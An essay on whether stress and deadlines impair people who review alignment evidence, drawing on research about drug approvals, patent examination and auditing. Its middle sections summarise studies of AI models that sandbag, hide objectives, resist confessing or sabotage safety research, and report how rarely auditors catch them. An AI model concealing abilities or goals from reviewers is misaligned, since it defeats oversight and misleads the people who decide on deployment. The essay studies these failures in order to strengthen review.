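Much of the conflict could be due to chance. Pabst and colleagues had 20 people in each of four groups. With two groups of 20, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is nearly four times the average effect of 0.17 in Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis. An experiment of this size will usually miss an effect that small, and any significant result will probably exaggerate it.

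Analysing parts of the data separately makes chance findings more likely. If stress has no effect, six independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one. Pabst and colleagues found a significant effect for losses and no significant effect for gains, but their direct test of whether the two effects differed was not significant.

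Sokol-Hessner and colleagues had more people and a better measure. The share of gambles a person accepts depends on several things at once, including their risk aversion, how much more they dislike losing than they like winning, and how consistently they choose. The researchers used 150 choices per person per day to estimate these separately. In their model, someone accepts an even chance of winning *G* or losing *L* when:

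*G*^*r* > λ × *L*^*r*

The typical values were 0.92 for *r* and 2.22 for λ, which measures loss aversion. With these values, a person needed a possible win of about $24 to risk losing $10. Under stress, λ was 2.19 and the required win was about $23. The confidence interval for the effect of stress on *r* ran from a fall of about 5 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent, so a large average change in *r* is unlikely. The method did detect a change on the second day, when people became more loss-averse and the required win rose to about $28.

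*Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022), a preregistered analysis of 194 people, also found no significant difference in risk attitudes. Aguirre's pilot study of 67 students, with Porcelli as mentor, found no effect of ice water on choices about gains. The pilot does not support the original finding, but a study that small could easily miss a real effect.

Stress may have a different effect when the risk falls on other people. In a second game, Bendahan and colleagues told people that a stranger would receive 10 francs if they took a certain 10 francs themselves, and nothing if they gambled. Stressed people were willing to gamble at the stranger's expense at lower odds of winning than unstressed people were. Studies of generosity under stress conflict, so this result needs to be replicated. It may still be relevant to a company that relies on a new AI model, which also takes risks on behalf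 of people who have no say.

### Cortisol over minutes and over days

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking*, pooled 66 results from 3,933 people and found almost no relationship between cortisol and risk-taking (*g* = −0.04, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.17 to 0.09). Testosterone and oestradiol were associated with slightly more risk-taking (*g* = 0.22 and 0.20). The analysis combined natural hormone levels with doses given by researchers, so opposite effects of cortisol in different circumstances could have cancelled out.

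Stress that lasts for days may affect risk-taking differently from stress that lasts for minutes. John Coates and colleagues found that the cortisol of traders in the City of London rose by 68 per cent over eight days as markets became more volatile. In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues reproduced that rise in 36 volunteers, who were not traders, by giving them cortisol tablets. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking cortisol or a placebo at any given time.

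The first dose more than tripled cortisol levels but did not detectably change people's choices. After eight days with cortisol about 69 per cent higher than on the placebo, people had become more cautious, and their average *r* had fallen from 0.50 to 0.35. The effect is easiest to see in a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. The certain payment a person would accept instead is:

certain payment = £100 × 0.5^(1/*r*)

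This gives £25 on the placebo and £14 after eight days of cortisol. The change is large, but it comes from a small experiment, and taking tablets differs from being under stress. The volunteers' heart rates did not change, and they were not facing a falling market.

*Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets* (Cueva, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reached the opposite conclusion about cortisol. *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, which reviews this research, warns that nearly all the results it discusses come from men. A weeks-long review of alignment evidence might resemble the eight days of tablets more than a few minutes of ice water, but these findings are too limited to predict that the reviewers would become cautious.

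### When nobody knows the odds

For gambles with stated odds, the best guess is that acute stress changes people's choices little on average, though it may make some people bolder and others more cautious. A company therefore has no good reason to expect stress to make its leaders either reckless or careful.

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from ambiguity, where they don't. Buckert and colleagues studied ambiguity by covering part or all of the bars that showed the odds. People chose the ambiguous option about half the time, whether or not stress had raised their cortisol. But participants knew from the instructions that every hidden probability was equally likely, so they could still work out that the average chance of winning was 50 per cent.

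Experiments can tell participants the odds, but nobody can tell an AI company's reviewers the probability that a model is trustworthy. They have to estimate it, and stress could affect the estimate even if it leaves their willingness to take risks unchanged. For example, a stressed reviewer might overlook the chance that the model had recognised a test, and so put the probability too high. Experiments that tell people the odds cannot detect this kind of mistake.

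## When fast intuition can be trusted, and whether alignment research qualifies

Fire commanders can often trust a judgment that comes to them in seconds, while stockbrokers usually can't. Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders succeed by recognising familiar situations, and Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting people's mistakes, so they expected to disagree about intuition. After several years of work, they agreed that whether an intuition can be trusted depends on the task and the person's training, not on how sure the person feels (*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein, 2009). By that test, alignment researchers seem able to trust their intuition for some of their work, but probably not for judging whether a more capable model will behave well.

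### Two conditions, and a warning about confidence

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition, which needs two things:

1. The environment must have high validity, meaning that cues a person can observe reliably predict the outcomes.
2. The person must have had enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

High validity doesn't require certainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but the better bet wins more often, so practice can teach them to find it. Experts can also rely on cues they can't name. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers eventually identified the signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

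Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because people feel sure when their evidence fits together, even if it is weak. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. He still felt certain after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

Suppose trustworthy AI models pass a safety test 90 per cent of the time and untrustworthy ones 30 per cent. A reviewer who starts at even odds should be 75 per cent sure after one pass that the model is trustworthy. Five passes on independent tests would justify being 99.6 per cent sure. But if all five tests check the same thing, so a model that passes one will pass them all, the reviewer should still be only 75 per cent sure. Five passes look equally consistent in both cases, and the reviewer may feel equally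 confident.

### A firefighter, an anaesthetist and a political forecaster

A firefighter's intuition about ordinary fires passes the test. Buildings usually show signs before they collapse, the results of a decision appear within minutes, and a long career includes many fires. That intuition may fail the test at an unfamiliar fire, as the small-town chiefs' did when the oil tank ruptured.

Anaesthetists can also trust their intuition when keeping a patient stable, because drugs have fairly regular effects on breathing and blood pressure, monitors show those effects quickly, and the work repeats with every operation. But an anaesthetist who never hears how patients are doing six months later has no reason to trust a hunch about their long-term recovery.

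Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think that large historical events are too complex to forecast. Feedback also takes years, and forecasters can explain away their errors, so they can grow more confident over a long career without becoming more skilled.

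In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed evidence on many occupations and found a similar divide:

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

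Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Checking AI models for hidden goals is more like spotting fraud. Shanteau found that experts do better when what they judge stays the same, but AI models change every few months.

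### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Robin Hogarth calls an environment kind if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. His best-known example of a wicked environment involves an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

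A later paper, quoted in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019), separates the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned. If the two don't match, lessons that were true in the first can fail in the second. Alignment researchers have this problem whenever they learn from today's models and apply the lessons to stronger ones.

Developers could also repeat the physician's mistake. If a model fails a safety test, they may train it until it passes and conclude that they have fixed the problem. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, warn that repeated safety training can fit a model to the tests and may even teach it to hide its misalignment. Developers would then trust the method more each time the model passed, even though the training had only taught it to pass the tests.

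### Which alignment judgments get clear feedback

"Judging alignment evidence" covers several tasks, and they do very differently on the two conditions:

| Judgment | Reliable cues? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Will this result hold up if someone repeats the experiment? | Usually | Clear, often within days |
| Does this study contain a planted flaw? | Some | Clear, once the person who planted it gives the answer |
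| Which of two methods will work better? | Weak | Clear, but only if someone tries both |
| Will training on this data make a model misbehave? | Some | Fairly clear, after training and testing |
| Will a more capable successor behave well? | Unknown | Late, from few cases, and possibly false |

The first two tasks let researchers practise and track how well they do. Work on known, measurable failures also gives them quick results. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which used 28 experienced safety researchers as its human baseline, cautions that success on such problems may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

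The successor question is much closer to political forecasting, and researchers have already failed to predict a major result. In 2025 they discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Some researchers have since said that they always expected training to generalise strangely, but nobody could have used that belief to identify which dataset to worry about.

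### Picking the better research idea

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested AI researchers' intuition directly. They asked 25 specialists in language processing to read summaries of two ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and predict which would score better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair.

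The majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With only 45 pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 63 per cent, so the group may have had a little skill. Wen and colleagues also report 60 per cent for the best specialist on each topic, but this is no evidence of expertise, because they picked those people after seeing the scores. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the average for a topic, the best of them would typically get about 69 per cent.

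The task did contain useful cues. Wen and colleagues trained an AI model on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes, and it got 64.4 per cent of the same 45 pairs right and 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. Before this training, it had done no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model, which got 77.1 per cent right after training, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without it.

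The specialists' main problem may have been lack of practice. No researcher sees the outcomes of thousands of paired ideas, and most never learn how the idea they rejected would have done. The specialists also seem to have treated mathematical content as a sign of quality, since they often chose wrongly when the more mathematical idea was the worse one.

Kahneman and Klein would expect a trained model to do better than people here, because formulas use weak cues more consistently. They cite a review of 136 comparisons between statistical and human judgment, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 and people in 8, and the rest showed no difference.

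### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People can also misjudge work they do every day if they never see the right comparison. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 software developers through 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task.

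| Source | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The exact slowdown is uncertain, since the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent more time, but the developers' error is hard to dismiss. They had plenty of experience and knew when each task was finished, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. METR, which ran the trial, later explained that it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers" (METR, 2025).

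The finding that AI slowed developers down is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported a second experiment in which tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4 per cent less for newly recruited ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. The true gain is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

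It is less clear whether people have become better at estimating their own gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake. METR (2026) also used records of seven staff members' work with a coding assistant to estimate that AI had cut the time for those tasks by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which it regards as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. Without a reliable measurement to compare with the survey, nobody can tell how far off the workers' estimates are, so a company that plans its safety work around how much time its staff feel AI is saving could easily plan badly.

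### Finding hidden problems in limited time

Timed audits come closest to judging alignment evidence. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data, did not. But the teams only had to work out what was wrong with one model, not which of several models had something wrong.

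*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested that harder skill. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared sets of five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a second team of three or four people had to identify which ones. In a practice round of 40 person-hours, the second team did fairly well, catching one of the two sandbagging models with no false positives. After learning its results, it received five harder models and 160 person-hours.

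This time the team judged only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly accused all three innocent models of sandbagging and said it was confident that one of the two sandbaggers was the only model fit for release. In a final phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models, which revealed abilities that the sandbaggers had concealed. The team then correctly identified the model it had recommended as a sandbagger, and finished with two of five right.

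The deadline did some harm in that last phase, because the team ran out of time to use its new method on every model and task. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have corrected two more verdicts. More time might have helped little in the earlier phase, when the methods that had worked on the practice cases were giving misleading results. This is only one team, and the game's rules may have encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence. Still, the case illustrates how practice on easy cases can leave people unprepared for hard ones.

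Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found a similar mismatch with an AI investigator in place of a human team. They tested it with various tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The same tool helped little with models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and then been trained more strongly not to confess. An auditor who learned to trust the tool on the first kind of model would trust it too much on the second.

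The largest test of people is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). A researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly and also produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience then examined these studies one at a time. They had 90 minutes for each study, could use AI assistance and run their own experiments, and knew that each study had a 50 per cent chance of being sabotaged.

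After 90 minutes, auditors of sabotaged studies were more suspicious than auditors of honest ones in only 59 per cent of random pairings, where guessing would give 50 per cent. After 30 minutes the figure was 51 per cent, but the improvement could be due to chance. Auditors fully identified a given flaw in 17 per cent of their opportunities. Those who found one serious flaw could still miss others in the same study.

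Accuracy this low is of little use when sabotage is rare. At one cut-off, auditors flagged 51 per cent of the sabotaged studies and 31 per cent of the honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 studies were sabotaged, auditors would flag 51 of those and about 3,070 honest ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged studies would be sabotaged.

### How good is the case for researchers' intuition?

A defender of alignment researchers could argue that these tests were unfair. Wen and colleagues' specialists judged brief summaries of other people's ideas, in pairs drawn from a deliberately difficult set. Taylor and colleagues' team faced opponents who had designed the models to fool it. In their daily work, researchers know their own systems, run experiments all day and quickly find out whether a bug has spoiled a result. They may be good at noticing when something looks wrong even if they can't predict results.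 Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an anomaly as a mark of real expertise.

Shenoy and colleagues' experiment also provides evidence that the cues exist. The auditors of each study together found more flaws than any one of them did, and 14 of the 33 flaws were fully identified by at least one person. The best AI auditors probably did somewhat better than individual people, but relying on them would mean trusting AI to check AI research.

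Chen and colleagues offer the most encouraging result on successors. They asked whether training a given model on a given dataset would make it more prone to a failure such as deception or flattery. Leading AI models did poorly when asked directly. On the 0.5-to-1 scale where 0.5 is guessing, none scored above about 0.65. A simple formula did much better, at 0.80, by combining four signals:

- how often that failure had appeared in earlier training runs
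- how consistently the data pushed towards it
- how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour in general
- how often the model already misbehaved before training

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, so some lessons from weaker models carry over.

This is evidence for measurement more than for intuition, since the formula succeeded where direct judgment failed. The formula also predicted only multiple-choice answers, and a model may behave differently in open conversation or when it has a reason to hide its goals.

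The defence of fast intuition is therefore convincing for researchers' everyday work but weak for the decision to trust a new model. When a researcher under time pressure says that a result looks like a bug, that judgment is worth considering. But a good record of spotting bugs gives little reason to believe a researcher who says that the next model feels safe, because that is a different kind of judgment.

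Companies could give researchers more of the feedback that reliable intuition depends on by having them write down their predictions, scoring those predictions, and regularly hiding flaws for reviewers to find. Shenoy and colleagues told auditors the right answer after every audit, but nobody completed more than ten, far too few to build the skill that chess players acquire over thousands of hours. More practice would probably help reviewers catch the flaws that people know how to plant, but it would be less useful against a problem that no one has thought of. A reviewer with a long run of successes might also be slower to suspect such a problem.

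## Whether professionals make more errors near deadlines

Most experiments on time pressure last a few minutes and use students, while the people who judge alignment evidence will be specialists working for weeks. Drug regulators and patent examiners are a closer comparison. They assess long technical applications to deadlines, and their mistakes sometimes come to light later. Their records suggest that hurried professionals approve applications they should have refused, though the evidence is stronger for patents than for drugs.

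### Four possible causes

If errors are more common near a deadline, there are at least four possible reasons:

- Reviewers read less of the evidence.
- Reviewers read as much as usual but accept weaker proof.
- Hard cases take longer, so more of them are still open when the deadline arrives.
- Reviewers are under stress, which impairs their reasoning.

Error rates can rise near a deadline even if reviewers are equally careful every day, because more of the hard cases may be decided then. Suppose 3 per cent of simple drugs and 12 per cent of complicated ones later prove unsafe. If a regulator approves 50 simple drugs and 10 complicated ones early, 4.5 per cent will prove unsafe. If it approves 10 simple drugs and 30 complicated ones at the deadline, almost 10 per cent will, and a later deadline would not make any of these drugs safer.

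### Drug approvals before a legal deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has aimed to decide nine in ten applications by a set date. The limit for ordinary drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement or treat conditions with no satisfactory alternative, it was six months. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in staff funding.

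Review deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the 12-month limit, approvals of ordinary drugs bunched in the twelfth month. When the limit fell to 10 months, the bunching moved to the tenth. There was no limit before 1993, and drugs that companies submitted then show no such pattern.

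It is harder to show that the bunching of approvals before deadlines made drugs less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved near the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. These problems were withdrawal from the market for safety reasons or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The FDA then found mistakes in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. The corrected figures were 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others.

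These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But with so few drugs, a few recording errors can change it noticeably.

The 2012 paper used a larger set of 337 drugs and controlled for each drug's disease, novelty and priority status, and for the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5 per cent of other drugs received a warning, about 15 per cent of those approved just before a deadline would. The paper's standard errors imply wide confidence intervals, from about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and from 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

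Carpenter and colleagues also matched drugs approved near the deadline with similar drugs approved at other times, and still found more problems among the near-deadline drugs. But researchers can match drugs only on what they know about them. A drug might reach the deadline because reviewers had spotted something worrying and spent months looking into it.

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli continued to object to the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*, saying it contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added those explanations, the link between the timing of a review and later safety action was no longer statistically significant. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) then analysed 219 drugs from the FDA's internal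 database and again found no link.

The FDA has an interest in this conclusion, but its economists had better access to the records. Their 2017 analysis included only 11 withdrawals and 30 black box warnings, so it could have missed a substantial effect. They suggest that reviewers could not have detected many of the later safety problems from the evidence they had. If so, more time would not have helped, just as it does not help in the speed-accuracy model when the evidence is very weak.

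Downing and colleagues did find a link. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.1 (reported in Healio, 2017). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of slower ones. Reviewers probably finish early when a case is easy, just as chess players move quickly in easy positions. This makes it more plausible that hard cases account for some of the safety problems with drugs approved near the deadline.

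There is also some evidence of how rushing could do harm. A drug's label covers doses, dangers and who should not take the drug, and the FDA usually settles the wording at the end of its review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors found that deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees about a drug once the agency had deadlines to meet. Reviewers may therefore rightly approve a drug but leave out a warning that doctors need.

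### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also hurry before dates that have no legal force. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

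Drug approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in other countries, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States or Europe. A worldwide cycle in drug development would not produce this pattern. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were finishing pending work before a break. An annual quota would have produced a rush in September, when the US government's financial year ends.

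Drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. Drugs approved at the end of a month showed a similar pattern. In years when December took a larger share of approvals, there were also more reports per December drug, as one would expect if reviewers were busier. Doctors, companies and patients submit these reports, so a popular drug can have many without being dangerous. In the US data, the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of each drug's market.

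December is a better test than the legal deadline because it comes at the same time for every application, however long the FDA has had it. A hard case is almost certain to come close to its own deadline, but it is no more likely to finish in December unless regulators hold it until then. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or how they worked, and had not spent unusually long under review. Companies also did not seem to be timing risky applications to benefit from laxer review in December, since drugs due for a decision that month, based on their submission dates, were no more harmful than others. Novelty is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but together these findings make hard cases an unlikely explanation.

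Hurried regulators approve more drugs, and their incentives may explain why. Cohen and colleagues point out that politicians and the press count approvals, while nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevents. A rejection also brings immediate complaints from the company, while it may take years to discover that an approved drug is unsafe.

The researchers estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. The lower figure starts from 77 December drugs a year, with about 1,200 reports each. A 20 per cent increase adds roughly 18,500 reports, and the calculation applies the US rate, at which about 7.6 per cent of reports involve a death. The estimate assumes that the drugs caused the reported deaths and that rushing caused the extra reports. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so it can't show whether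 the rush did more harm than good.

### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new enough for legal protection. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) report that US examiners spend an average of only 18 hours on an application. In that time they have to read it, search for earlier inventions, write any rejection, answer the applicant's arguments and often interview the applicant's lawyer.

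Patent examiners get less time per application as they are promoted, because the patent office expects experienced people to work faster. Each promotion cuts the hours by about 10 to 15 per cent, and five cuts of 12.5 per cent would leave about half the original time. In data on 1.4 million applications, examiners at a senior grade had a 29 per cent higher grant rate than examiners at a junior one, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

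That comparison alone doesn't show that lack of time was responsible. Senior examiners are more experienced, and Written Description (2014), a blog on patent scholarship, cites earlier research by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat that found experienced examiners grant more patents. They may have learned to recognise good applications, or lenient examiners may stay in the job longer.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, dealt with this by following the same examiners through successive promotions. A simplified version of the comparison is:

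grant rate = examiner's usual rate + general trend + effect of experience + effect of grade

Comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotion removes lasting differences between examiners, such as natural leniency. The effect of promotion can also be separated from that of experience, because the time allowed falls suddenly at promotion while experience builds up gradually. If an examiner grants 60, 61 and 62 per cent of applications in the three years before a promotion, experience alone would bring the next figure to about 63 per cent. If it is 66 per cent instead, the promotion probably accounts for the extra three points. Examiners are promoted at different times, so a change in policy or in the economy is unlikely to produce the same jump for all of them.

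Grant rates rose after patent examiners were promoted, and examiners spent less effort searching for earlier inventions. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, later challenges in the United States and foreign patent offices' decisions on the same inventions also suggested that the extra grants were mistakes. Without this evidence, the higher grant rate could mean that examiners had previously been too strict.

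The design provides strong but imperfect evidence that lack of time caused the results. Promotion can also bring higher pay and less supervision, and a senior examiner whose work nobody checks might become more lenient even with plenty of time. But lack of time is the simpler explanation, because the other changes would have to occur at promotion after promotion and also make examiners search less.

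Less searching leads to more patents because the examiner has to justify a rejection. An examiner who runs out of time before finding an earlier invention has no grounds to refuse. The same could happen at an AI company that approves a model unless its reviewers find a flaw. If the developers had to prove the model safe, running out of time should in principle lead to refusal. But drug companies have to prove their case to the FDA, and the December figures suggest that regulators still lean towards approval when they are in a hurry.

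Frakes and Wasserman recommend giving examiners more time. They calculate that doubling it would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. According to Jotwell, they expect the change to cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal and application costs alone. These estimates are extrapolations, since no promotion doubles an examiner's time, but they suggest that quick reviews can cost more money than they save.

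### Doctors who diagnose quickly

Doctors usually decide much faster than regulators, but researchers can give many doctors the same case and score their answers. In 2016, ALQahtani and colleagues reported an experiment in which residents (doctors training in a specialty) diagnosed eight written cases. Some learned after each case that they were falling behind schedule. Their accuracy averaged 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the rest, which means they made about 37 per cent more errors.

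Two earlier studies did not find that working faster led to more errors. In 2012 Sherbino and colleagues found that residents who diagnosed a case quickly were more likely to be right, but, as in chess, this could be because easy cases take less time. Norman and colleagues (2014) ran a better test by telling one group of residents to be quick and another to be careful and thorough. The careful group took about 89 seconds per case and the quick group about 69, but both got about 45 per cent right.

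These results can all be true. Norman's quick residents set their own pace, so they could slow down when a case puzzled them, and nobody told them they were late. ALQahtani's residents may have read less, worried more, or both. The extra 20 seconds in Norman's study also brought no new information, because the facts in a written case don't change, whereas a doctor with an extra day can order another test. So the study is good evidence that thinking longer about the same facts may not help, but it doesn't show that doctors need no time to gather more facts.

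The commentary *Premature closure? Not so fast* (Dhaliwal, 2017) gives an expert diagnostician's view of the charge that doctors settle on an answer too soon. There is reason to be wary of this charge, because people usually make it after a diagnosis has turned out to be wrong, while a doctor who stops just as early and is right gets credit for efficiency. If quick diagnosis is right 95 per cent of the time, researchers who study only errors will see the other 5 per cent and conclude that speed is dangerous. To test whether it is, they have to compare quick and slow diagnoses, including the correct ones.

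By Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, that defence is strongest for familiar illnesses and for doctors who learn what happened to their patients.

### Auditors and managers

Auditors check a company's accounts within a budget of hours and before a fixed filing date. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) reviews research that identifies time pressure as one of the main reasons auditors cut corners. Some sign off work before finishing it, and others don't test every item in a sample. In one experiment covered by the review, auditors under pressure skipped items only when the risk of a serious mistake in the accounts was low, which is a sensible way to save time if they judged the risk correctly.

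In a study by Braun, auditors under time pressure focused on the number and size of errors and paid less attention to signs that the errors might be deliberate. A rushed reviewer of an AI model could likewise count its failures without checking whether they formed a pattern. In an experiment by Glover, however, time pressure made irrelevant information less likely to influence auditors' judgment. Pietsch and Messier apply to auditors the idea that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines, but warn that findings from general psychology may not carry over to auditing.

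In interviews, staff at audited companies told researchers they could use time pressure to influence auditors, by setting earlier deadlines or handing over evidence late. An AI company's product team could put the same pressure on its safety reviewers, perhaps without meaning to, by delivering a finished model a few days before the launch date.

There is less evidence about managers. Maule and Summers note that nobody had tested whether laboratory findings on time pressure apply to experienced managers making decisions at work. The professionals in their survey recalled six ways of adapting to time pressure, whereas earlier experiments had suggested four: working faster, concentrating on the most important information, relying on habit, and ignoring the deadline. Managers can sometimes renegotiate a deadline, which students in an experiment usually can't do, so experiments may exaggerate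 the harm deadlines do at work.

### Telling the causes apart

The studies differ in which causes they can test:

| Study | Less evidence read | Lower standard of proof | Hard cases left to the end | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs near legal deadlines | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Drugs approved in December | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Patent examiners after promotion | Likely, since they searched less | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
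| Residents told they were behind | Possible | Possible | Ruled out, since everyone had the same cases | Possible |
| Auditors who skipped items | Observed | Possible | Not tested | Possible |

None of these studies isolates the effect of stress, because nobody measured the reviewers' hormones or heart function, or compared calm and stressed people who had equal time. Patent examiners have less time for years, so a stress response lasting an hour or two is unlikely to explain their extra grants. Stress is a more plausible explanation for the residents' poor scores, but reading too fast could explain them equally well.

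Reading less and accepting weaker proof are also hard to separate, though they may lead to different errors. Reviewers who only lower their standard will wrongly approve more applications and wrongly reject fewer, while those who read less may make more errors of both kinds. Jotwell reports that hurried examiners' rejections were no more likely to lead to appeals, which suggests that wrong rejections did not increase. But patent examiners who search less will find fewer grounds for rejection of any kind, so wrong rejections might not increase even if examiners are reading less.

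Studies of drugs can't use this clue because they cover only approved drugs. An AI company could avoid the problem by keeping records of the models it approves, refuses or delays, and of what reviewers had read when they decided. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if a regulator approves a drug just before a holiday or the end of the year, it should review the drug again in January before letting it go on sale. This safeguard doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

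## Whether groups correct or compound errors under pressure

A patent examiner works largely alone, but an AI company would probably show its alignment evidence to several people, which could help a great deal. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in a safety test. There is then an 83 per cent chance that at least one of them notices it (1 − 0.7⁵). But if a reviewer who notices the flaw mentions it only half the time, the chance that the group hears about it falls to 56 per cent. *Good and bad group performance* (Tindale, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports that groups do better than individuals on most kinds of task but sometimes do worse, occasionally with severe consequences. Pressure could make groups worse by discouraging people from speaking up or from listening to those who do.

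### Janis's model of groupthink

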